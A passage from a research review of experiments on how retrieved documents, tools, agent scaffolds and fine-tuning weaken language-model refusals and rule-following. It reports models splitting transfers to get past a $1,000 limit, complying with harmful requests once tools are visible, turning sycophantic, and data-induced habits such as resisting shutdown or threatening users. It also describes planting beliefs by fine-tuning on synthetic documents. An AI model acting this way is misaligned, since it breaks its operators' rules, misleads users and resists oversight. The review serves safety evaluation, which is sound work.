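| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Supplying the answer raised average accuracy from about 17% to 66%. Every model's responses were also judged harmful most often in this condition, though less often than they were accurate. The judges passed some accurate responses that described historical events or non-violent crimes, which Indira Saravanan and Fraser think the judges should probably have flagged in context. The judges also passed accurate responses that said the information was for educational purposes only and then gave it in detail.

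Accuracy and harm therefore have to stay separate, and a harm rate from a single judge isn't very reliable. ShieldGemma, one of the three judges, flagged 0.2% of the responses about fraud, while WildGuard, another judge, flagged 16.2% of the same responses. The judges did agree on the general pattern across the four conditions, so the ranking of the conditions is more trustworthy than any individual percentage.

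Random documents gave the lowest rate of judged harm in all five models, lower even than no documents. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the models were told to answer using only the documents, and when given articles about gardening they often replied that the documents didn't contain the information. In one case, Phi-4 refused a question on ethical grounds when it had no documents, but with random documents it said only that the articles were about plants. Both replies are safe, but the second came from missing information, and Phi-4 would stop giving it once someone supplied a more relevant document.

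The result still weakens two explanations of the earlier findings. If any retrieved text destabilized a model, as Yu and colleagues proposed, or if a long input distracted it from its safety training, random articles should have had the same effect. The comparison is weaker evidence against the length explanation, because the random articles could be much shorter than the related ones. In the researchers' sample question, they came to about 8,000 characters, compared with 34,000 for the related articles. Better evidence against length is that a single article with the answer produced more harm than two or three related articles without it.

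An and colleagues suggest that a harmless document on a dangerous topic brings out what the model already knows. Of the five models, only Qwen was judged clearly more harmful with related documents than without any. Judged harm rose slightly in Phi-4 and stayed about the same or fell in the other three. When asked about dispersing a chemical agent, Qwen refused if it had no documents. Given related articles, it noted that they didn't contain the answer, then offered a list of steps from memory.

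Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, seem at first to contradict this. They collected 1,405 real web pages on the topics of 320 harmful requests, and had a model rate each page from 1, for pages that argue against the harmful behaviour, to 5, for pages that help with it. A judge then scored the answers of eight open models from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The averages were:

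| Page supplied | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| Argues against the behaviour | 2.25 |
| Neutral | 2.71 |
| Helps with the behaviour | 2.91 |

Unrelated pages again did not make answers more harmful, but pages that warned against the behaviour raised the average harm score by 25%. One model refused to write a bomb threat, then wrote a detailed one when given a page for fire wardens about evacuating a building. The harmful details in such answers were often missing from the page, and masking the words that identified the topic made the model refuse again. Both observations support the idea that a related page leads the model to use knowledge it already has.

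The two experiments agree more closely than their averages suggest, as the three models they have in common show. With pages that argued against the behaviour, Qwen2.5-7B went from 1.97 to 2.90, Llama-3.1-8B from 1.76 to 1.93, and Gemma-3-12B from 2.02 to 1.97. Indira Saravanan and Fraser, using related articles, also found a clear increase for Qwen and little or none for the other two. Four of the eight models in the later average belong to the Qwen family, which helps explain why that average is so high. A model's reaction to a harmless page on a dangerous topic seems to depend mostly on the model, and probably on how its developer trained it.

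Pages with different ratings may also have differed in length, authority or detail. How a page reached the model affected the score less than which page it was. The average score was 2.47 when the researchers pasted the text into the prompt and 2.66 when the model fetched the same page with a tool in response to the harmful request.

These results don't fit well with either prediction about knowledge gains, that they would be harmless or that they would lead a model to give extra help only with requests it couldn't answer before. The articles containing answers partly support the second prediction, since models gave correct answers they hadn't given without documents. But Llama-3-8B in the first experiment, and Qwen in the later ones, also stopped declining requests they could have answered without the documents. Documents on unrelated topics caused no harm, though, and when Yu and colleagues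 tested Llama 3.2 on 250 harmless prompts, web search made no significant difference to how safe its answers were.

### Supplying what a model never learned

Most of the models discussed so far could give harmful answers but tended to refuse. The filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues instead tests models that lack the information. These models had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, so only missing information could lower their scores.

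The filter first picked out every document with at least two terms that are common in papers on dual-use biology. The strict version removed all of these documents. A milder version, which the team used in the last part of training, passed them to a small classifier that put the harmless ones back. Running the filter took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the remaining knowledge in two ways, since models can do well on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. On the original questions, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and compared the probability it gave each one. They measured general knowledge as the average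 score on four standard tests.

| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their higher multiple-choice scores may reflect leftover clues in the options. Any loss of general knowledge was too small to measure reliably. One filtered model scored half a point lower than the unfiltered one, and the other scored almost two points higher. But these are small models with modest abilities, and four broad tests could miss the loss of a specialized but harmless skill.

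Filtering has other drawbacks. The classifier in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) has a precision of 44% when set to catch 98% of the target documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless text. Filtering may also make it harder to teach a model when to refuse. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtered models could still recognize the subject removed from their training data. But when trained to refuse questions about that subject, models whose data had been filtered by removing whole documents tended to refuse ordinary requests too. Removing only the relevant words or word fragments worked better.

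O'Brien and colleagues ran an open-book test in which supplying the missing information undid the protection that filtering had given. They had a model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert who hadn't read the abstract and trivial for one who had.

The test may make filtering look weaker than it is. Finding a fact in an abstract only takes reading, while a dangerous project would require information from many sources and practical skills that papers often leave out. A model that was never trained on the subject might fail to search for the right information or combine it correctly. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that someone who can give a model the right document could have read it without the model's help. They see a possible benefit too, since a company could keep the sensitive documents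 in a separate database and let the model use them only for trusted users.

A document that contains the answer also weakens a model's unwillingness to answer, but does not eliminate it. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 41% of the harmful questions when given a document containing the answer. A related document without the answer can weaken unwillingness in some models by prompting them to use what they already know. It should have much less effect on a model that never learned the subject, because that model has no such knowledge to use. Researchers could test this by training a filtered model to refuse harmful requests and running it through the four conditions of RAG-Safety-Bench.

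A developer might also try to withhold information from a model by having the search tool refuse certain queries. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested how agents react to such refusals, using questions without an available answer rather than harmful ones. A refusal with an explanation made Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 much more likely to say that they couldn't answer, and it cut their made-up answers by 84%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory instead. Blocking a search therefore does little to limit a model that may have learned the answer in training, which is more likely with more capable models.

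### Larger and newer models

Nearly all the evidence on documents and harmful requests comes from small open models or from commercial models that companies have since replaced. No published test seems to have given documents to the leading models of 2026 while changing nothing else. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them the questions would have broken the companies' terms of service.

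The older results give some reason to expect larger models to do better. An and colleagues found that safe documents raised the unsafe-response rate from 0.3% to 7.8% in Llama-2-7B, but only from 0.5% to 2.7% in the 70-billion-weight version. Nawal and colleagues found that pages arguing against the behaviour raised the harm score by 0.97 in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and by 0.18 in one with 32 billion. But all the Gemma models that Yu and colleagues tested, which had between 1 and 27 billion weights, became less safe as agents.

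Nawal and colleagues also ran a smaller version of their experiment on six commercial or very large models. Pages arguing against the behaviour raised the harm score in all six, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Change in harm score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | +0.07 |
| o4-mini | +0.07 |
| GPT-4 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 |

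The change for the first three is too small to matter much in practice. The two Gemini models changed about as much as the small open ones, whose average was 0.45. Good safety training can apparently make a model almost immune to harmless documents on dangerous topics, but a developer can't assume a commercial model has this immunity.

Companies also use filters with their models. Most of these experiments leave filters out, but Nawal and colleagues tested several. A filter that read only the web pages missed most of them, including 61% of those that directly helped with the harmful behaviour. One that read the request and the page together caught 86% of the harmful pairs and blocked none of the 488 harmless ones. But when the researchers replaced the harmful request with a neutral request to summarize the same page, it caught only 35%, so it was responding mainly to the request. A filter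 that checked the finished answers reduced the share of harmful answers to 5.1% with web pages and 3.6% without, but it also blocked more than a fifth of the acceptable answers.

The closest test of newer models is *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), which includes GPT-5.5. It found large drops in refusals under attack, but the agents it tested had chemistry tools and their own scaffolds, so its results can't separate the effect of added information from that of the tools.

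## Experiments that give a model tools or a scaffold

Unlike a retrieved document, a tool changes what a model can do as well as what it reads. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argued that inferring an agent's safety from its chat answers requires separate evidence. Several 2026 experiments provide some of that evidence by testing the same model weights with and without tools.

### How a model acts

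A language model uses a tool by writing text in a special format. The developer puts *tool definitions* in the input, each of which names a tool, describes it and lists the details it needs, such as the amount and destination of a bank transfer. The model can then reply in ordinary words or write a *tool call*, which names a tool and fills in the details. Software runs the call and adds the result to the input, and the model continues from there. In a common design called ReAct, the model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result until it gives a final answer.

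Safety training consists largely of examples in which the model declines in words. A model could learn from these to write "I can't help with that" without learning to withhold the tool call, which can take effect before anyone reads the reply.

### A bank with a 1,000-dollar limit

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) used a simulated bank to test how access to tools affects model safety. The bank's rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each received 50 requests of each of five kinds under each of three conditions: without tools, with a transfer tool that let violations through, and with one that blocked them. There were 1,500 runs in total.

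The table shows how often the models with tools attempted a forbidden transfer, including attempts that failed. The last column shows how often Mistral gave advice that broke the rules when it had no tools.

| Kind of request | Llama, with tools | Mistral, with tools | Mistral, advice without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% | none reported |
| Presented as an internal adjustment | 85% | 76% | none reported |
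| Needs arithmetic first | 82% | 57% | 18% |
| Claims special authority | 44% | 26% | 2% |
| Describes an emergency | 12% | 18% | 18% |

In one example, the user asked for a transfer of $2,000 and called it an internal correction. The model replied that the amount was over the limit when it had no tools, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had them.

The abstract describes a jump from "perfect compliance" in text to violation rates of up to 85% with tools. But a model without tools can't make a forbidden transfer, so its rate is zero by design. It is fairer to compare forbidden transfers with tools to forbidden advice in text. Llama gave no forbidden advice, so its behaviour seems to have changed when it got the tools. Mistral's compliance in text was not perfect (see the last column), and in emergencies it broke the rules equally often with and without tools.

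The reasons for the violations are also unclear. A weak model could break the limit through bad arithmetic. Llama broke it far more often on plain requests than in emergencies, which doesn't fit the idea that pressure causes violations. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley also compared attempted violations with completed ones. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs and completed one in 41%. They conclude, correctly, that blocking can make a system look safer than the model inside it, but the size of the gap probably comes from the experiment's design. Each condition had 50 runs, and 41% of 50 isn't a whole number. The figures would fit two conditions pooled together, with 82 attempts in 100 runs and 41 of those attempts in the 50 runs where the software blocked them. If so, Llama attempted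 forbidden transfers equally often with and without blocking, and completed only half of them because blocking was on in half the runs.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), a larger experiment, supports that reading. It gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tools for handling sensitive records. Most of the requests were attempts to manipulate the model. Blocking forbidden tool calls did not detectably change how often the models attempted them, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. Blocking did reduce how often private data appeared in the answers, by 6 to 31 points under neutral instructions, so a count of completed violations depends on the blocking as well as on the model.

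### Seeing a tool and using it

The bank experiment introduced the tools and the power to use them at the same time. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated these steps in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open models the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a test set for agents, and measured how often the models refused in each setting. The table shows four of the models and the average of all eight.

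| Model | Chat | Told it is an agent, no tools | Tools visible, told to answer in prose | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 78% |
| Average of eight | 92% | 94% | 77% | 53% |

Telling the models that they were autonomous agents made little difference to how often they refused. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even though the instructions asked for an answer in prose, and telling them to act lowered refusals further.

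The scoring method changes between the second and third columns. A judge model scored the answers given without tools, but when tools were visible, a program checked only for the harmful tool call. The program would miss harmful help given in prose, so the third column probably undercounts compliance.

A chat model may also decline only because it lacks the tools it needs, which would make chat look safer than it is. Rodríguez and colleagues checked for this and found that at most about 5% of chat answers to harmful requests gave a lack of tools as the only reason for declining. The check is weaker for the two Llama models because they usually declined without giving any reason.

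The researchers found an internal signal that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat, and it still did so fairly well when the models had tools. But at the same signal strength, a model was less likely to refuse with tools than without. The gap was widest for requests that appeared less harmful according to the signal. The models still detected harm when they had tools, but tools seem to raise how harmful a request must appear before a model refuses it.

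Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured the same gap using only requests that a model had already declined in chat:

divergence = (declined in chat, but made a forbidden call with tools) / (declined in chat)

This prevents a model from scoring badly just because it rarely refuses. Across five open models, divergence ranged from 10% in Command R 7B to 52% in Qwen3-14B. When the model had tools, the prompts mentioned them by name, so the wording changed as well as the setting. A system prompt with explicit safety rules cut divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen.

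Low divergence can simply mean that a model rarely uses tools. Command R made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. Cartagena and Teixeira make a similar point about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Claude made no calls at all in 74% of runs, so they attribute its lead mainly to avoiding tools rather than to better judgment. This seems too harsh, because in most of their scenarios any call to a tool that opens sensitive data counted as forbidden, so making no call was often the right decision. Checking whether the model still uses tools for legitimate requests would help distinguish caution from general reluctance.

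Measuring refusals only at the first step can make an agent seem less safe than it is. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), agents that operate a phone refused misuse tasks much more often over a full run than at the first step. A late refusal still prevents some harm, but the agent may already have done part of the task.

### Newer models with harmless tools

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that accept images, several of them released in the spring of 2026. The harmful requests paired a picture with a question, such as a photo of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The models answered with and without four tools, which zoomed in on the picture, read text in it, labelled objects and ran Python code in a sandbox. None of these tools could affect the outside world.

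The share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose in all eleven, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% in GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% in Claude Opus 4.7, and from 27.1% to 31.4% in Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest increase was in GLM-5V-Turbo, from 38.7% to 51.3%. These changes are much smaller than those in the bank or on AgentHarm, but the tools have no obvious connection to the harm.

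In the most informative control, the models had only a zoom tool, which in one version returned the original picture unchanged. Although this fake tool added no information, the failure rate was 34.2% with it and 34.0% with the real one. This rules out the explanation that zooming removed the harmful part of the picture from view.

The instructions don't explain the increase either. Takehi and colleagues tested five commercial models with short and detailed instructions, each with and without tools. Tools raised the failure rate by about 4 points with either kind of instructions, while the instructions alone changed it by at most half a point. Failures rose more, from 33.1% to 48.2%, in Google's own version of Gemini 3 Flash that inspects images with tools. That comparison is less controlled, because Google may have changed more than the tools.

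The researchers suspect that tool results make a model pay less attention to the original request. Failures became more common as a model made more tool calls, but this is weak evidence, because a model that recognizes a harmful request immediately has no reason to call a tool. Repeating the request and picture just before the final answer was a better test, and it reduced failures in all the models they tried. As with the safety reminders given to search agents, the models could still use at least some of their safety training.

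### Scaffolds on ordinary safety benchmarks

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, reached what looks like a more reassuring result. The study covered six leading models of early 2026, with 60,112 scored answers and a plan registered before data collection. Its four benchmarks measured social bias, truthfulness, *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

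- The ReAct scaffold offered a calculator, a text search of the prompt and a scratchpad.
- The critic scaffold had a second copy of the model review the answer for safety and accuracy, after which the first copy could revise it.
- The *map-reduce* scaffold split the question into parts, gave each part to a separate call of the model (a "worker"), and combined the results in a final call.

Direct answers were safe 75.9% of the time on average. The rate was 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce.

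To decide whether a difference of less than a point matters, Gringras used *equivalence testing*. An ordinary significance test looks for evidence that a difference isn't zero. Failing to find such evidence doesn't show that two systems are equally safe, because the study may simply be too small. In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be unimportant, here 2 percentage points, and then tries to rule out anything larger in either direction:

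change ≤ −2 points, and change ≥ +2 points

The systems count as equivalent if both possibilities can be rejected at the 5% level, which is the same as the whole 90% confidence interval lying between −2 and +2. The interval was −1.19 to −0.30 for ReAct and −1.37 to −0.28 for the critic, so both passed. Neither interval contains zero, so both scaffolds lowered the average, but by less than the margin. A small study with an interval from −6 to +5 would find no significant difference but couldn't establish equivalence.

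A scaffold can pass the equivalence test on average but fail it on individual benchmarks. Across ReAct, the critic and map-reduce on the four safety benchmarks, only 4 of the 12 combinations passed. The critic, for example, made models more willing to answer "unknown" on the bias test. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on items where "unknown" was correct because the passage didn't settle the question, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on items where the passage contained the answer.

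### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points, but much of the loss may have come from how the scaffold changed the questions. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the workers usually received their part of a question without the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, half included the options at the start, but almost none of the workers' prompts did. The workers wrote open-ended answers, and the final call, which received the full question, had to turn them into a choice.

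To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt for 200 questions about bias and truthfulness. The share of the loss this recovered is

recovery = (score with options restored − score without) / (direct score − score without)

Claude Opus 4.6 answered 189 questions safely when asked directly, 157 with ordinary map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce when the options were restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered 29 of the 32 lost safe answers, or 91%. Recovery was 40% to 66% in three other models and zero in Llama 4. These results suggest that losing the options explains much of the drop in safety in most of these models. However, the restored version also included an instruction for workers to consider the options, which may account for some of the recovery.

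A separate experiment with five of the models compared the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the format therefore moved the safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, more than ReAct or the critic did on average. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. Removing the options raised these scores while map-reduce lowered them, possibly because map-reduce needed another call to convert partial answers into one of the original options, and that call could choose wrongly. The format experiment had no such step, since the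 judge scored the open-ended answer itself.

### What the average hides

On sycophancy, map-reduce seemed to make almost no difference. The average share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose by 0.4 points. The individual models tell a different story:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
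| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

The large drop in Opus's score and the large rise in Llama 4's nearly cancel out in the average. A company that used Opus with this scaffold would therefore have a much more sycophantic system than it would expect from the direct test or the average change. Llama 4's gain doesn't necessarily mean better judgment, since making its choices more random would also raise a score as low as 11%.

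There was a similar trade-off on the benchmark of harmful and harmless requests. Map-reduce raised the average score by 8.4 points, mainly because some models refused fewer harmless requests. But Llama 4's refusal rate for harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. A single score for appropriate refusal can therefore improve even when a model complies with more harmful requests.

Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the software for this study and was also one of the models tested, which Gringras discloses as a possible source of bias. With Opus excluded from the average, map-reduce still lowered it by 5.6 points.

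### Why the two results can both be true

The bank experiment found that tools led models to break rules, while Gringras found that ReAct made almost no difference. But the bank experiment counted forbidden transfers by two older models, whereas Gringras mostly scored multiple-choice answers by newer ones. The ReAct tools also could not do anything more dangerous than arithmetic. Models called a tool in only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with a record of their steps, and usually just answered the question.

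The result from newer models with image tools is also compatible with Gringras's average. Only 125 of the 2,617 items in the main study were harmful requests that a model should refuse. Suppose that ReAct raised the failure rate on those items by 5.7 points, as image tools did, and changed nothing else. The overall score would fall by

(125 / 2,617) × 5.7 ≈ 0.3 points

The difference is well within the 2-point margin. The equivalence result is good evidence that a simple scaffold doesn't greatly change the average score on this mix of benchmarks, but very weak evidence that models still refuse harmful requests when given tools.

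### More information or an unfamiliar setting?

Most of these experiments don't give the model new knowledge. The bank models received the same rules with and without tools, and the transfer tool taught them nothing about the rules. Rodríguez's models refused less often as soon as the tools were visible. The fake zoom tool is the clearest case because it returned a picture the model already had. The most likely explanation is that safety training poorly covered inputs containing tool definitions and tool results.

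Models can also give harmful answers without using the tool at all. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages and scored their answers whether or not they used it. The overall rate of harmful answers is

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm after a call) + P(no call) × P(harm without a call)

Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, and all of its answers after a fetch were harmful. It also gave harmful answers to 64.5% of the requests for which it fetched nothing, so about 67% of its answers were harmful overall (0.078 × 100% + 0.922 × 64.5%). A test of tool calls alone would have missed most of the harmful answers, which came from knowledge already in the weights. Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answers when it made no call, but 60% of its answers after a call were harmful. This difference doesn't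 show that the retrieved page caused the harm, because a model is also more likely to fetch the page when it is already going to comply.

If the unfamiliar setting is the main problem, better training might fix it, such as including unused tool definitions when teaching a model to refuse. Some evidence suggests that refusal can carry over to tool use. When Nawal and colleagues trained models to decline harmful requests in plain text, some of the models also made fewer harmful tool calls while still using the tool for harmless requests.

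Search tools probably have both effects, since they change the setting and supply information. In the earlier experiment with web pages, a page's content mattered more than whether it arrived through a tool.

None of these experiments measured how much the tools improved ordinary performance on matched tasks, so they can't compare a knowledge gain with a reasoning gain of equal size. A cleaner experiment would test a model with information in the prompt, to show the effect of the knowledge, and with a tool that returns nothing useful, to show the effect of the setting. It would also test the model with a tool that returns the same information, and measure performance on harmless tasks that need that information.

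## Experiments that train new content into a model

A company can add knowledge of its field to a model by training the material into the weights instead of retrieving it for each question. Because this changes the same weights that the model's safety training depends on, it might weaken the effects of that training regardless of what the material says. The content might also change the model's behavior, for instance if it describes how AI systems act.

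### Harmless material, weaker refusals

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on harmless, general-purpose instructions made both models give more harmful answers (cited in Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, 2025).

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) tested material closer to what a company would use. Paramkusham trained three small models on medicine, law or finance, with up to 15,000 examples per field, such as medical exam questions and questions about contracts. Training left the original weights fixed and adjusted only added weights, which made up less than half a percent of the total. Each model received 200 harmful requests. The table shows the share each model didn't refuse, averaged over three training runs.

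| Model | Before training | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama refused nothing initially, so its refusal rate could not fall. Paramkusham also trained every model on a second version of the data with misleading statements added, which made no consistent difference. Across both versions, Gemma and Llama refused less often in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the average change was only 3.3 percentage points. The amount of training data doesn't explain the pattern, because the law data had more examples than the medical data but did less damage.

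On a test of truthfulness about common misconceptions, Gemma's score fell from 0.531 to 0.462 after medical training, while Llama's rose from 0.434 to 0.456 after legal training. A developer who checked only truthfulness would have concluded that legal training made Llama slightly safer.

Paramkusham doesn't report how much each model improved in its new field, so it's unclear how large a knowledge gain caused the loss. The study also detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", so a model that rambles harmlessly counts as not refusing. An earlier version wrongly reported that legal training raised Llama's rate to 70%, because Llama had started to write "can't" in its refusals with a curly apostrophe, which the search didn't recognize.

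Fraser and colleagues found much larger effects with general-purpose data. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, two well-known sets of instructions with human-written or machine-written answers. Each set had 14,624 examples and excluded all safety-related questions. They repeated every training run five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Both models became substantially more willing to fulfil harmful requests in every case.

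The size of the effect varied by chance. After four passes through Dolly, one copy of Llama fulfilled 73% of 440 harmful requests and another fulfilled 82%, although both had the same training data and settings. Results also varied when the researchers repeated the test on a single trained model. It responded to a request for insults about Asian students with a reprimand in one test and with the insults in another.

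Changing only the seed made a difference of 9 points, which is larger than most of the changes in Paramkusham's table. The small average rise in that table is still credible because nearly all the comparisons show a rise, but the result for any one model and field is much less certain. The two studies used different harmful requests and different scoring, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

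By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became less willing to fulfil harmful requests when Fraser and colleagues trained it on the same data through the company's own service. This is probably because OpenAI adds its own safety measures during or after training.

### How new training overwrites old training

The usual explanation is that new training overwrites part of the old, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. Each step of training moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on the new examples:

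θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

θ again stands for the weights and L for the loss, here on the new examples. ∇L is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula refers to refusals. If a step that improves medical answers also makes a refusal less likely, training takes it anyway.

Refusals may be easy to overwrite. Paramkusham cites research showing that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and other research showing that the weight changes that matter for safety overlap with those that matter for general ability. In an invented example, a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 97% of the time. After training on thousands of examples that all go straight to the answer, it does so 85% of the time. Harmful answers rise from 3% to 15%, although the model can recognize a harmful request as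 well as before.

Fraser and colleagues tested whether training alone was enough to cause the damage. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with Llama's own. Training on these did far less harm than training on the original answers, and one pass through the Dolly questions even made the model slightly safer. The damage therefore depends on what is new in the answers.

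It is less clear whether new facts or a new style of answering caused the damage. Fraser and colleagues point out that the questions covered general topics the models already knew, which suggests that style was the cause. They also cite a finding that, among harmless examples, those containing lists or mathematical formatting do the most damage. Training on school mathematics can also weaken refusals. A direct test would be to teach a model the same new facts twice, once in its own style and once in someone else's.

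Mixing safety examples into the new data should counteract overwriting, but only with suitable examples. When Paramkusham added a popular set of human-approved answers, Gemma refused fewer harmful requests, and after medical training it failed to refuse more than half of them. Most of the answers in that set were simply helpful, and training on the set alone raised Gemma's rate of failing to refuse from 1.5% to 24.5%. This agrees with the formal account by Chen and colleagues, in which substitute safety data protects less as it becomes less like the original safety data.

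### Old bird names and a 19th-century model

Overwriting can explain how a model loses a habit, but not how it acquires one that appears in none of its training examples. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from *Weird Generalization* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). Training on outdated bird names gave a model a 19th-century persona, which also appeared on questions unrelated to birds.

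Research on human learning would predict a purely local effect. A person who memorizes the bird names in an old field guide doesn't start to believe that Queen Victoria is on the throne.

Researchers disagree about why models are different. One proposal is *persona selection*. A model's original training text comes from many kinds of writer, and the model learns to imitate all of them. Further training then strengthens whichever kind of writer would most plausibly have produced the new examples, along with that writer's other traits. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a model initially gives odds of 1 to 1,000 that it should write as a 19th-century author, and that such an author is nine times as likely as a modern one to use each old name. After n names the odds are

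odds = (1/1,000) × 9ⁿ

The odds are still below even after three names but rise to about 6.6 to 1 after four. The example shows how a few narrow facts could shift a very general assumption, though training doesn't literally perform this calculation. Ye and colleagues also mention other explanations, based on ordinary learning from data or on the geometry of a model's internal states.

How far a persona spreads may follow a regular pattern. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often models show a trained persona inside the subject of training and outside it. For a given pair of subjects, results from five models fell close to one line:

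Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = a + b · Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If, for illustration, a is −1 and b is 1, a persona that appears in 50% of answers inside the subject appears in 16% outside it, and one that appears in 84% inside appears in 50% outside. For unsafe personas, b was generally smaller when training changed only the later layers of the network. Predictions were less accurate for some models and subjects.

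The effects of training also depend on the setting in which it takes place. A system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the input, can give a model a persona different from its default. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that when researchers first brought such a persona closer to the default, the effects of later training under that prompt spread more widely to other settings.

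People are bad at predicting these effects. Ye and colleagues assembled thousands of small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers that gave models habits unrelated to their content, such as resisting shutdown or threatening users. They asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the sets and choose a habit each would cause from a list of eight. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most sets caused several of the habits. GPT-5.6 scored 86%, but much of its lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the sets caused.

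Ye and colleagues searched for data that had such effects, so these sets provide little evidence of how often ordinary data has them. Many of the effects were also modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained the model again on the same examples. Still, finding nothing alarming when reading a set of training data is weak evidence that the data is safe.

### Teaching a model a fact with synthetic documents

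Most of the remaining experiments use synthetic document fine-tuning. The method used by Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, works as follows:

1. The researchers write a detailed description of a world in which some claim is true.
2. A language model turns it into a varied collection of documents, such as news articles, textbook pages and academic papers, and then criticizes and revises them.
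3. The researchers add an equal number of ordinary web pages. They also put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.
4. The model trains on the mixture by predicting the text, as it did in its original training.

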